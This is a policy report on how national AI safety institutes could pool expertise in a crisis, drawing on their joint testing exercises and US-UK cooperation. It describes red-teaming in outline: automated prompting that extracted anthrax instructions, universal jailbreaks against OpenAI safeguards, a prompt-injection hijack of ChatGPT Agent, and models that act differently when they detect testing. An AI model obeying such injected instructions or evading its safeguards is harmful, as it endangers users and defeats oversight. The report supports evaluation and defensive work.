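# Pooling expertise among national AI safety institutes during a crisis

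## What the institutes are and what pooling would require

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments in Asia, Europe, Canada and Australia followed. Official names vary (safety institute, security institute, centre, office), so this report uses "institute" for all of them. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

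Most institutes are small, and an emergency involving AI could require more analysis than any one of them can produce in time. The obvious remedy is to pool their expertise by lending each other staff, sharing testing tools or dividing up the work. How much they could pool depends on what the institutes can do, what the law allows them to do and what they have promised one another.

### What an institute does

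One of the largest is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which The New York Times described in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). On the day of the newspaper's visit, four specialists were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused, so they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. Specialists call this red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The testers pass their findings to the developer, whose engineers try to fix the fault and report back.

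Other staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. One evaluation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. It takes a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster. Other teams study how chatbots shift political opinions and whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, groups the work of all the institutes into research, testing, and guidance for government and industry.

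In a crisis, a government without an AI safety institute would have to take the developer's word for most of what it needs to know. Suppose a widely used model is reported to give working attack code to anyone who phrases the request in a certain way. Ministers would want to know whether the report is true, how much damage an amateur could do with the code, whether the developer's repair holds and whether rival models have the same fault. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. That is quick for a scientific assessment but would be slow for a minister who has to decide tomorrow. UK AISI's researchers also work without any information on how developers train their leading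 models.

### The ten members

The best general comparison of the institutes dates from 2024, when CSIS found that most had annual budgets of around $10 million and that the more established ones had 20 to 30 staff. Britain was far ahead, at about £50 million a year, and still is. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which implies a budget of about $80 million for UK AISI.

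Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient. He proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

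Legal power is scarcer than money among the institutes. In the CSIS comparison, only the EU's member, the European Commission's AI Office, had a regulatory role. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. UK AISI has no similar power. It depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In autumn 2026, a White House request interrupted its access to new models for 17 days.

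Elsewhere, institutes usually work with developers under memorandums. Australia's AI Safety Institute has several. South Korea's institute signed one with OpenAI in June 2026, making South Korea the fourth country to do so after the US, the UK and Japan, according to IANS's *South Korea Joins OpenAI's AI Security Alliance as 4th Nation* (2026). The Korean memorandum provides for joint work on an evaluation framework and an exchange of technical information, but this falls short of a right to examine a model on demand.

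In the table, a dash means that none of the accounts cited here contains a published figure or name.

| Member | Institute and parent body | Staff | Budget | Legal power to obtain models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, Department of Industry, Science and Resources | – | – | No regulatory role (2024); memorandums with developers |
| Canada | The Canadian institute, federal innovation department | – | C$50 million pledged in 2024, period unspecified (CSIS) | No regulatory role (2024) |
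| European Union | AI Office, European Commission | About 50 expected in its safety unit (2024, CSIS) | – | Yes, under the AI Act |
| France | INESIA, under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry | – | – | No regulatory role (2024) |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | – | No regulatory role (2024); partnership with OpenAI |
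| Kenya | – | – | – | No regulatory role (2024) |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | – | – | No regulatory role (2024); memorandum with OpenAI |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | – | – | No regulatory role (2024) |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | About 100 (May 2026, The New York Times) | £360 million in total; near $80 million a year | None; developers' goodwill |
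| United States | CAISI, National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Department of Commerce | – | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026, Roll Call) | None; voluntary agreements |

Because capacity is so uneven, pooling would mostly mean a few members helping the rest. CSIS suggested a similar arrangement in 2024, with the United States, Britain and Singapore doing more of the work and Kenya and Australia contributing in specialised ways. The AI Office is also one of the stronger members. It was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests in the Network's 2025 joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

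### The Network since Seoul

The Network grew out of an annex to a summit declaration. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on the annex at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, and the UK government published it as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It ends with a "shared ambition" to build an international network. Kenya became a member of the Network without having signed the statement, while Germany and Italy signed but did not become members.

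The ten members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and adopted a mission statement. The United States took the chair. NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the launch left governance, structure and meeting frequency for the members to discuss. When the directors met again in Vancouver in July 2025, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed nine members present. Kenya was not on the list, although it had taken part in an earlier joint test of models in several languages.

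In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name. Britain became Network Coordinator, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. In Seoul in July 2026, members marked the completion of their first best practice guide and agreed to turn next to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as UK AISI reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Some members also meet in pairs. The Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 people over two days, according to 春夏冬's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026).

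Neither the two founding texts nor these later announcements give the Network an emergency role. The Seoul Statement comes closest. It lists steps that "may include" monitoring AI harms and safety incidents, sharing technical resources, and exchanging information about models "as appropriate". The mission statement, issued six months later, omits incident monitoring and sets out four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The testing priority covers joint tests and the sharing of domestic results, which again members "may" do where appropriate.

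No member took on a duty to assist the others. There is no secretariat, only a chair and later a coordinator, each a national government with its own institute to run. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, UK AISI described the coordinator's job for 2026 as leading the work on more detailed guidance. Governments and charities pledged the $11 million announced in San Francisco for research on synthetic content, such as AI-made images and audio, not for a common fund. South Korea's share was $7.2 million over four years. CSIS described decision-making as consensus, or opt-in, by default.

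UK AISI's February 2026 summary of the members' discussions lists two open questions that are important for pooling: what information evaluators should share, and what they should prioritize when money, people and time are short.

American aims in the Network have also changed. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which NIST (2025) introduced as industry's main contact point for testing. In February 2026, NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI seeks practices in the Network that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promised that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests there. A NIST (2026) presentation the following month listed five focus areas for CAISI, including shaping the international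 environment to support the adoption of American AI. On CAISI's page, NIST also gives it the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

None of this forbids CAISI from helping a partner in an emergency, and one caused by an American model would probably count as an American interest. But the help might also lead a foreign regulator to restrict that model, and CAISI's stated aims would then be a reason not to help.

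### An AI crisis and three forms of pooling

In this report, an AI crisis is an event involving AI that requires governments to make decisions within hours or days and needs more technical analysis than one institute can supply. The slow effect of chatbots on political opinion may be serious, but it doesn't qualify because it leaves time for ordinary research. A dangerous fault that UK AISI can examine alone in an afternoon is urgent, but it doesn't qualify either because it requires no pooling.

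For the model that gives out attack code, an institute could borrow two cyber specialists from a partner, or borrow the partner's test programs and run them itself. It could also divide the work with several partners, so that one checks the developer's fix, another tests rival models and a third works out what an amateur could achieve. Each arrangement needs, to different degrees, free specialists, security clearances, access to the model, a legal basis and someone entitled to ask.

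**Lending staff** first requires having people to spare. UK AISI has about 100 employees in total, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff even in ordinary times. In a crisis that crosses borders, the lender's own ministers will want the same people at the same time. Recruiting more is hard because pay below the senior ranks stops at £145,000, while AI companies offer millions. The host also needs a lawful way to bring the visitor in. CAISI takes on outside experts through federal hiring and guest researcher arrangements, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, and neither seems suited to admitting a foreign official within days.

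Clearance could be the harder obstacle. UK AISI works with Britain's security agencies and shares much of its research only with selected agencies and companies, so a visitor whose clearance the British government did not accept would probably be kept out of the most sensitive work. Nationality alone need not be a bar, since an American, Xander Davies, leads one of UK AISI's red teams. But he is an employee, and a loan raises questions that employment does not, such as who gives the visitor orders and what the visitor may report home. If the developer's agreement covers only the host's own staff, the developer also has to consent.

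**Sharing testing infrastructure** requires fewer available specialists, since software is easy to copy. Several institutes already use Inspect, UK AISI's open evaluation software. But the borrower still needs engineers who learned the tool before the crisis and, most importantly, access to a model to test. A partner cannot pass on access that a developer granted to that partner alone. Sharing test material also requires clearances and legal permission, because questions about pathogens or network attacks can do harm if they leak. An official with authority over that material has to approve its release.

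**Splitting the analysis** requires the most access of any form of pooling, because every participating institute needs the same version of the model at the same time. Outside the EU, this requires the developer's consent. The institutes must also be able to combine their results, and NIST noted after the Network's first joint exercise that small differences in method can change results. Finally, the institutes need a legal basis for exchanging results, and CSIS warned in 2024 that they might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models.

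In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues for openness with some exceptions, which UK AISI summarises as dangerous weapons and cyber datasets and insights into how to break safeguards. Withholding these details from publication is sensible, but in a crisis they may be just what a partner institute needs.

Someone also has to assign the work. France's INESIA has published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise. Under its approach, evaluators first settle which decision their work will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only where those tests find something. This would suit a crisis well, but one person would have to make those choices for all the institutes involved, and the announcements of the coordinator's role include no authority to assign work.

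The request itself could reach the wrong person in Washington. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is also CAISI's acting director. CAISI's official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, following a presidential order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly, and that three of its senior officials were to move to the White House and report to them. The same month President Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar. A British official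 with an urgent request could plausibly address it to the acting director, Kratsios, Cairncross or Clayton.

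## Three joint testing exercises and the guidance that followed

Between November 2024 and July 2025 the members of the Network published three joint tests of AI models. These are the Network's closest recorded example of pooling expertise, because the institutes shared test questions, ran each other's software and divided up the analysis. The members mainly wanted to learn how to test together, and they treated the scores as secondary. None of the tests was a rehearsal for an emergency.

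The second and third exercises had two strands each, so the table has five rows. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. A dash means the members published no figure.

| Exercise | Models | Test material | Attempts per task | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot (November 2024) | Llama-3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | – | US, UK, Singapore |
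| Second, safeguards in different languages (February 2025) | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts in each of 10 languages | 1 | Singapore; Japan and Australia also tested one language each |
| Second, cybersecurity (February 2025) | Mistral Large | 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean; 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark | 10 | UK |
| Third, data leakage and fraud (July 2025) | Two agents, one with open weights | 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each of 9 languages | 1 | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations |
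| Third, cybersecurity (July 2025) | Two open models | 119 hacking tasks from two public benchmarks | 10 | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |

### Three institutes and one maths test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024 on a model that anyone can download, and their technical staff met weekly. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model. This hardly mattered because the members were trying out the procedure.

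One of the easy benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step before answering. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, compared with 96.4% in the American test and 94.8% in the British one.

To find out why, the teams exchanged their code and output logs and read the model's replies together. They traced the gap to two settings. One was the limit on the length of a reply, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). If a model writes out its reasoning and hits the limit before giving its final answer, the grading program finds no answer. The other was parsing, the step in which the grading program picks the final answer out of the text. If the program is written to find a bare number and the model ends with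 a full sentence, the program can mark a correct solution wrong. Once the teams had fixed the code, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%.

On the second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, the teams wrote different prompts on purpose. It tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. Britain gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time refining their instructions and got 82.7. (These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale up to 100.)

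The difference this time did not come from a bug. The British figure is probably closer to what the model does for a casual user, and the American one to what it does for someone who puts effort into getting results from it. Either could be the right figure to give a minister, depending on the question. The published margins of error, only 0.3 to 0.4 of a point, don't help in choosing between them because they cover random variation within one institute's method and leave out the much larger differences between methods.

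The US ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, alone. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the US had supplied worked examples only in English. The members discussed the results and saw a need for native speakers.

### How translation and grading change a score

Native speakers did much of the work in the second exercise. Singapore and Japan led its multilingual strand, and the members published a summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), less than three months after the pilot. The full multilingual results first came out in June 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports them in detail.

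The members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). Singapore ran the prompts on both models. A third AI model graded each reply as acceptable or not, and then people who could read the language graded it again. By the human grades, one model gave acceptable replies 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, and jailbreaking was the weakest category.

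Translation changed the meaning of some prompts. In one, the English word "forge", referring to handwriting, became *menyalin* in Malay, which just means "copy" and made the request fairly innocent. The Telugu prompts were translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu, so they carried over any mistakes from the first step. The Canadian institute graded the Cantonese replies by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had already expired, so a prompt meant to test respect for copyright no longer tested it. The models also added to the confusion by switching languages, and one answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

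The choice of grader mattered even more. The AI grader and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese replies, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 8.3% of the French ones. Japan's institute published a full breakdown for 400 replies by one model:

| | People: acceptable | People: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI grader: acceptable | 319 | 40 | 359 |
| AI grader: unacceptable | 0 | 41 | 41 |
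| Total | 319 | 81 | 400 |

From the same replies, an institute that relied on the AI grader would report that the model failed about 10% of the time, while one that used people would report about 20%. The AI grader missed half of the bad replies, but it raised no false alarms here, so it could still be used to find some bad replies quickly. Across the languages, graders most often disagreed about replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. The AI grader tended to pass these replies because of the warning.

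Human graders were also inconsistent. Korea's four reviewers disagreed in several cases, and some changed their minds on a second reading. When the model explained how someone might disable copyright enforcement, the French grader thought the French reply was detailed enough to act on, but the English grader thought a similar English reply was not. The Japanese team noted that its graders could see which model had written a reply and what the AI grader had decided. This may have pulled the human grades towards the AI ones, in which case the true disagreement between them was larger.

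The exercise's most useful finding for crisis work may be that some attacks succeed more often in Japanese or Korean than in English, which an English-speaking institute would have missed on its own. Japan's institute tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides or inserts text to override a model's instructions. Against one model, the attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Korea found a similar pattern. Of the 127 cases in which an attack worked in only Korean or only English, 98 were in Korean. A developer's fix that works in English could therefore still fail in Korean or Japanese, and a partner institute with native speakers could find that out faster than the UK or US institute.

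Britain ran the cybersecurity strand of the same exercise. The strand included 800 attempts at hacking tasks (40 tasks in two languages, ten times each) and 130,000 other attempts (13,000 French prompts, ten times each). The members summarised the method but gave no scores. They said the review afterwards was shorter than in the pilot because everyone had agreed on the prompts beforehand and used Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software.

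### Agents with tools

The third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with agents and the software tools they use. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the Network's largest. Singapore again led the work on everyday risks, here fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers wrote simulated tools, such as a pretend email program, so that no agent could do real damage.

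The tasks came in three kinds. In some, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money, and the agent passed if it did the job and ignored the instruction. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a batch of messages when one of them contained a password. The larger agent passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%.

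These figures are harder to interpret than the chatbot results, because an agent can pass because it is incompetent. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that graded the Farsi results investigated and concluded that the agents were worse at carrying out Farsi instructions, including malicious ones. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they improved. Incompetence could also lower a score. In English, the agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the innocent tasks, often for technical reasons. In a handful of English tasks, the agents appeared to notice that the setting was a simulation, so they might have behaved differently outside it.

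Even the English baseline differed between chapters of the report. The larger agent passed 60% of the English tasks according to the French chapter, but 57.1% according to the Farsi chapter. The two teams may have treated unassessable cases differently, but the report doesn't explain the gap.

AI graders did worse on agents than they had on chatbots. To grade an agent, a grader has to follow a whole sequence of actions. For example, when an agent began a fraudulent transfer and then stopped to ask a question, human graders failed it because it had partly complied, but some AI graders passed it. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

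UK AISI led the cybersecurity strand, which looked more systematically at how settings affect scores. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia first ran two models, labelled E and F, under the same conditions, and then each varied a different setting. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and Intercode, a set of 79 easier ones. In one baseline, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode tasks and 10.5% of the Cybench tasks, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Models have since improved so much that these scores are mainly of historical interest, but the effects of the settings are still instructive.

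One example is temperature, which affects how a language model chooses each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. At a low temperature, the model nearly always takes the most likely candidate, and at a high one it takes unlikely candidates more often. When the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried a much wider range of actions on the Intercode tasks, but its average score fell by about 39%. Model F hardly changed, probably because it had two other settings that removed the least likely candidates, while Model E had no such filter. Two institutes could therefore test the same model at the same temperature and get different scores if only one of them used the filters.

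The number of attempts also affected the results. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some of its ten attempts but not others, so with a single attempt, its results on those tasks would have been partly luck. The testers found that uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five would have been nearly as good as ten. The fraud and leakage strand had only one attempt per task.

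Other settings made less difference than the testers expected. Model E used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the allowance produced almost no extra successes because the model was mostly repeating itself. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents found other ways to run Python and their success rates fell only slightly. However, Model F used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode. An institute with a small computing budget could easily run out before noticing such an increase.

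Errors by the testers caused some of the failures. The instructions for one task told the agent to open encrypt.txt when the file was named encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The scores probably understate what both models could do, although more capable models could perhaps have worked around these faults.

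The published findings also contain an error. In the detailed analysis, Model E loses accuracy as the temperature rises, but the report's closing list of findings and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the shorter account for the public, attribute this to Model F. The detailed analysis is almost certainly right, since several separate calculations in it agree. The error did no harm, because both models were anonymous and the point was methodological. But it went uncorrected through a process that took months and involved nine members, and it appeared in the summary, the part a busy official would read.

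### Who took part

The members divided the work by what each could offer. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, Canada graded Farsi and Telugu, and France and Korea tested variations of their own. Kenya, Canada and Korea helped analyse the hacking attempts, although they had not run any. Smaller institutes can evidently contribute to a joint test, at least when someone else supplies the computing and the software. Some of the labour came from outside government. Australia used researchers from its national science agency, a university and three other organisations, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). In an emergency, these researchers might be the quickest help available, if the government could show them the material.

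The United States' role after the pilot is less clear. The full reports on the second and third exercises name the same nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. But Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten countries.

Both counts for the second exercise can be right. The full report covers only the multilingual strand, while the February 2025 summary also covers the cybersecurity strand, for which it credits the US with input and analysis. Adding the US to the nine participants makes ten countries, if the EU counts as one.

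There is no such evidence for the third exercise. The only visible American contribution is a piece of software the testers used, a version of Cybench that CAISI had written and published. The Japanese notice most likely gave the size of the whole Network, which NIST also describes as ten countries. So the United States, the member with the closest ties to the leading AI companies, helped lead the first exercise, had a smaller part in the second and probably did not take part in the third.

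### From lessons to guidance

The United States was more prominent in the next phase, when the members turned from testing to writing guidance. CAISI hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and in February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI summarised. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they run it;
- describe their methods so that others can repeat them;
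- choose settings to suit the purpose;
- check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and whether they apply outside the test;
- consider different languages and cultures.

NIST called this consensus preliminary and said it reflected much of CAISI's own work. Most of the points address a problem from the exercises. Under the third, for example, the three pilot teams would have had to say whether they were measuring the model's ordinary or best performance on SQuAD2.0.

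Besides the questions about sharing and priorities, the members left three others open: whether evaluators should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, how to test a complete AI product as opposed to the model inside it, and how flexible a report template should be. A common template would save several institutes a good deal of work if they had to merge their findings overnight, but in February 2026 the members had not agreed on one.

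The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026, goes into more detail. To make results comparable, it separates grading from the prompts and settings that produce the replies, whereas the pilot had mixed the two. The same graders should always apply the same criteria. The prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out the most that each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

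If evaluators adjust their prompts, they should use one set of questions for tuning and keep another for the final score. Otherwise they fit the prompt to the test questions, and the score will overstate the model's ability. As a starting point, the document suggests using a handful of questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score.

The rest of the guidance is largely about keeping records. Evaluators should note the exact version of the model, the company that hosted it, the version of the test code, the sampling settings and whether the safeguards were on. The host matters because one company may have compressed the model or shortened the text it can handle, while another has not. Evaluators should also begin with small trial runs, keep the full logs and compare AI graders with people on a sample of replies. With records like these, the pilot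 teams would have spent much less time searching for the cause of Singapore's low maths score.

The document leaves out most of the tests that a crisis would require. It covers automated tests that use existing questions to measure what a model can do. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps an amateur, building new tests, and interpreting results. In the earlier example of a model that gives out attack code, an institute would have to attack the safeguards to find out whether the developer's repair holds, and run a study with people to find out what an amateur could do with the code. The Network has not agreed on a common method for either.

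UK AISI mentioned no fourth joint exercise in its account of the July 2026 meeting, and no member appears to have announced one since.

### What the exercises leave untested

The exercises are good evidence that, on a planned test, the institutes can agree on a method, divide up the languages and analysis, and find the cause when their numbers differ. They also got better at working together, as the time saved in the second exercise shows. It is much less certain that they could do the same in an emergency.

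Speed is the most obvious difference between the exercises and a real incident. The pilot ran over two months, for one model and three ready-made benchmarks. The second exercise took less than three months to produce a summary and about four more to produce a full report, and the third came out five months after the second's summary. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute discovered on 28 July 2026 that agents in one of its own cyber tests were acting against real people and organisations on the internet, and it contained the incident within about an hour. The comparison is a little unfair to the exercises, because containing an incident is simpler than analysing a model. A future exercise would also avoid some of the delay, since the software and many of the translated prompts now exist. Human grading would still be slow, and the results suggest that AI graders can't yet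 replace it.

The same incident exposed a weakness in how the members had divided the work. Singapore ran nearly all the tests in its strands, and Britain led both cybersecurity strands. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that Britain paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its evaluation work only around 1 October. If another member had needed help with a dangerous hacking model in August or September, Britain, the Network's usual leader on the subject, would have been unable to run the highest-risk tests.

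Secrecy was hardly an issue because nearly all the test questions were public, except the internal benchmark that France supplied to Britain. That loan is an encouraging sign that members will share unpublished material with each other, but it is little evidence of whether they would share classified material. Anyone could download the named models, so no developer or government had to agree to share them. Unreleased models are different. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that UK AISI's access was interrupted in autumn 2026 when the White House asked for an American review before the British tests.

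The members also never had to settle a disagreement that mattered. In the pilot, the three teams opened their code and logs to each other, and none of them had anything to lose by being wrong. According to the summary of the second exercise, the results should not be treated as a verdict on whether a model was unsafe or fit for release, but governments would want that verdict in a crisis. One institute might report that a repair had worked and another that it had not, with a check of the code turning up no error. The institutes might have used different prompts, as with SQuAD2.0, or judged the same kind of reply differently, as the French and English graders did. The Network has no published procedure for deciding which finding governments should act on.

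## The US-UK partnership and the exchange of staff

Network members did not report lending each other any staff for their joint exercises. Such a loan is most likely to have happened between the American and British institutes. They are the two oldest, they deal with the same AI companies, and their governments have twice put staff exchanges in writing. If these two have not lent each other staff in ordinary times, other pairs will probably struggle to do so in an emergency.

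### What the two governments promised

The United States and Britain agreed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods and infrastructure. They also planned joint research and at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. The Network's pilot exercise of November 2024 appears to meet the aim of a joint test.

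The summary says only that the institutes intend to "explore personnel exchanges", which they could do for years without sending anyone. The publicity went further. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised "expert personnel exchanges" near the top of the page, and the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* described an agreement to share access to models and "enable expert talent transfers".

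The summary also makes information-sharing subject to national laws and contracts. The most important contracts here are probably those under which developers show an institute their unreleased models. If a company gives UK AISI confidential details, the memorandum does not entitle UK AISI to pass them to the US government.

In September 2025 the two governments repeated the promise in a wider agreement that also covers nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom lists "exchanging talent between the Institutes" as an aim of the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI. The agreement creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to spend money. It takes effect only alongside progress on a separate economic deal, so a trade dispute could delay an exchange of AI testers.

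### What came of the promises

Neither government appears to have announced a secondment between the two institutes. Both had good reason to announce the first one, because they had advertised exchanges so prominently, and the 2025 agreement doesn't mention any existing scheme. A secondment may still have taken place without publicity, since institutes don't always report staff moves.

Britain planned to put its own staff closer to the American companies. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* records that UK AISI announced a San Francisco office in May 2024, and Government Technology covered the plan in *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco*. It is unclear whether the office ever opened. An undated AI Security Institute recruitment page lists eight vacancies, all in London, but this is weak evidence that it didn't, because an open office may have no vacancies.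 A San Francisco office would make it easier for British staff to meet developers, but they would not be on loan to CAISI.

The two institutes have a better record of testing together. In November and December 2024 they published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each institute had run its own tests before the models were released. According to EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*, the American institute had signed agreements with both companies that August, and the Claude test was the first joint evaluation by the two governments.

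The US and UK institutes pooled their work on models that were not yet public, which required the developers' agreement. The Network's exercises did not attempt this. The joint work shows that two institutes can split the analysis of an unreleased model when the developer wants them to and knows the release date in advance. It does not show whether lending staff works, since each institute could do its share with its own people.

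### OpenAI's account of the two institutes

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes in detail what each institute did inside the company's systems. OpenAI wrote it partly to advertise the partnerships, so it probably leaves out whatever went badly. It is still useful because it lists the access the testers needed.

In May 2025, UK AISI began testing the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent by trying to defeat them. OpenAI gave the British team unpublished prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that look for dangerous use. OpenAI also turned off some defences so that the team could test others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

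The team looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a whole range of forbidden requests. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the team attacked again. The two sides met about once a week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to retrain its classifiers, the programs that sort harmful content from harmless. Some vulnerabilities came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation.

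UK AISI believed the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed an ordinary user attempting it.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released version, where it found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. At first CAISI thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with planted instructions that hijacked the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

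The company gives no comparable repair time for the British findings. Weak safeguards probably take longer to fix than a software flaw, because a classifier trained to stop one jailbreak may still miss the next. Repair time in a crisis would therefore depend heavily on the type of fault.

OpenAI attributes CAISI's success to a team that combined cybersecurity with expertise in AI agents, and the British team combined red-teaming with biosecurity. This is a good argument for institutes to lend each other staff, since one with good hackers but no biologist could benefit from borrowing a biologist.

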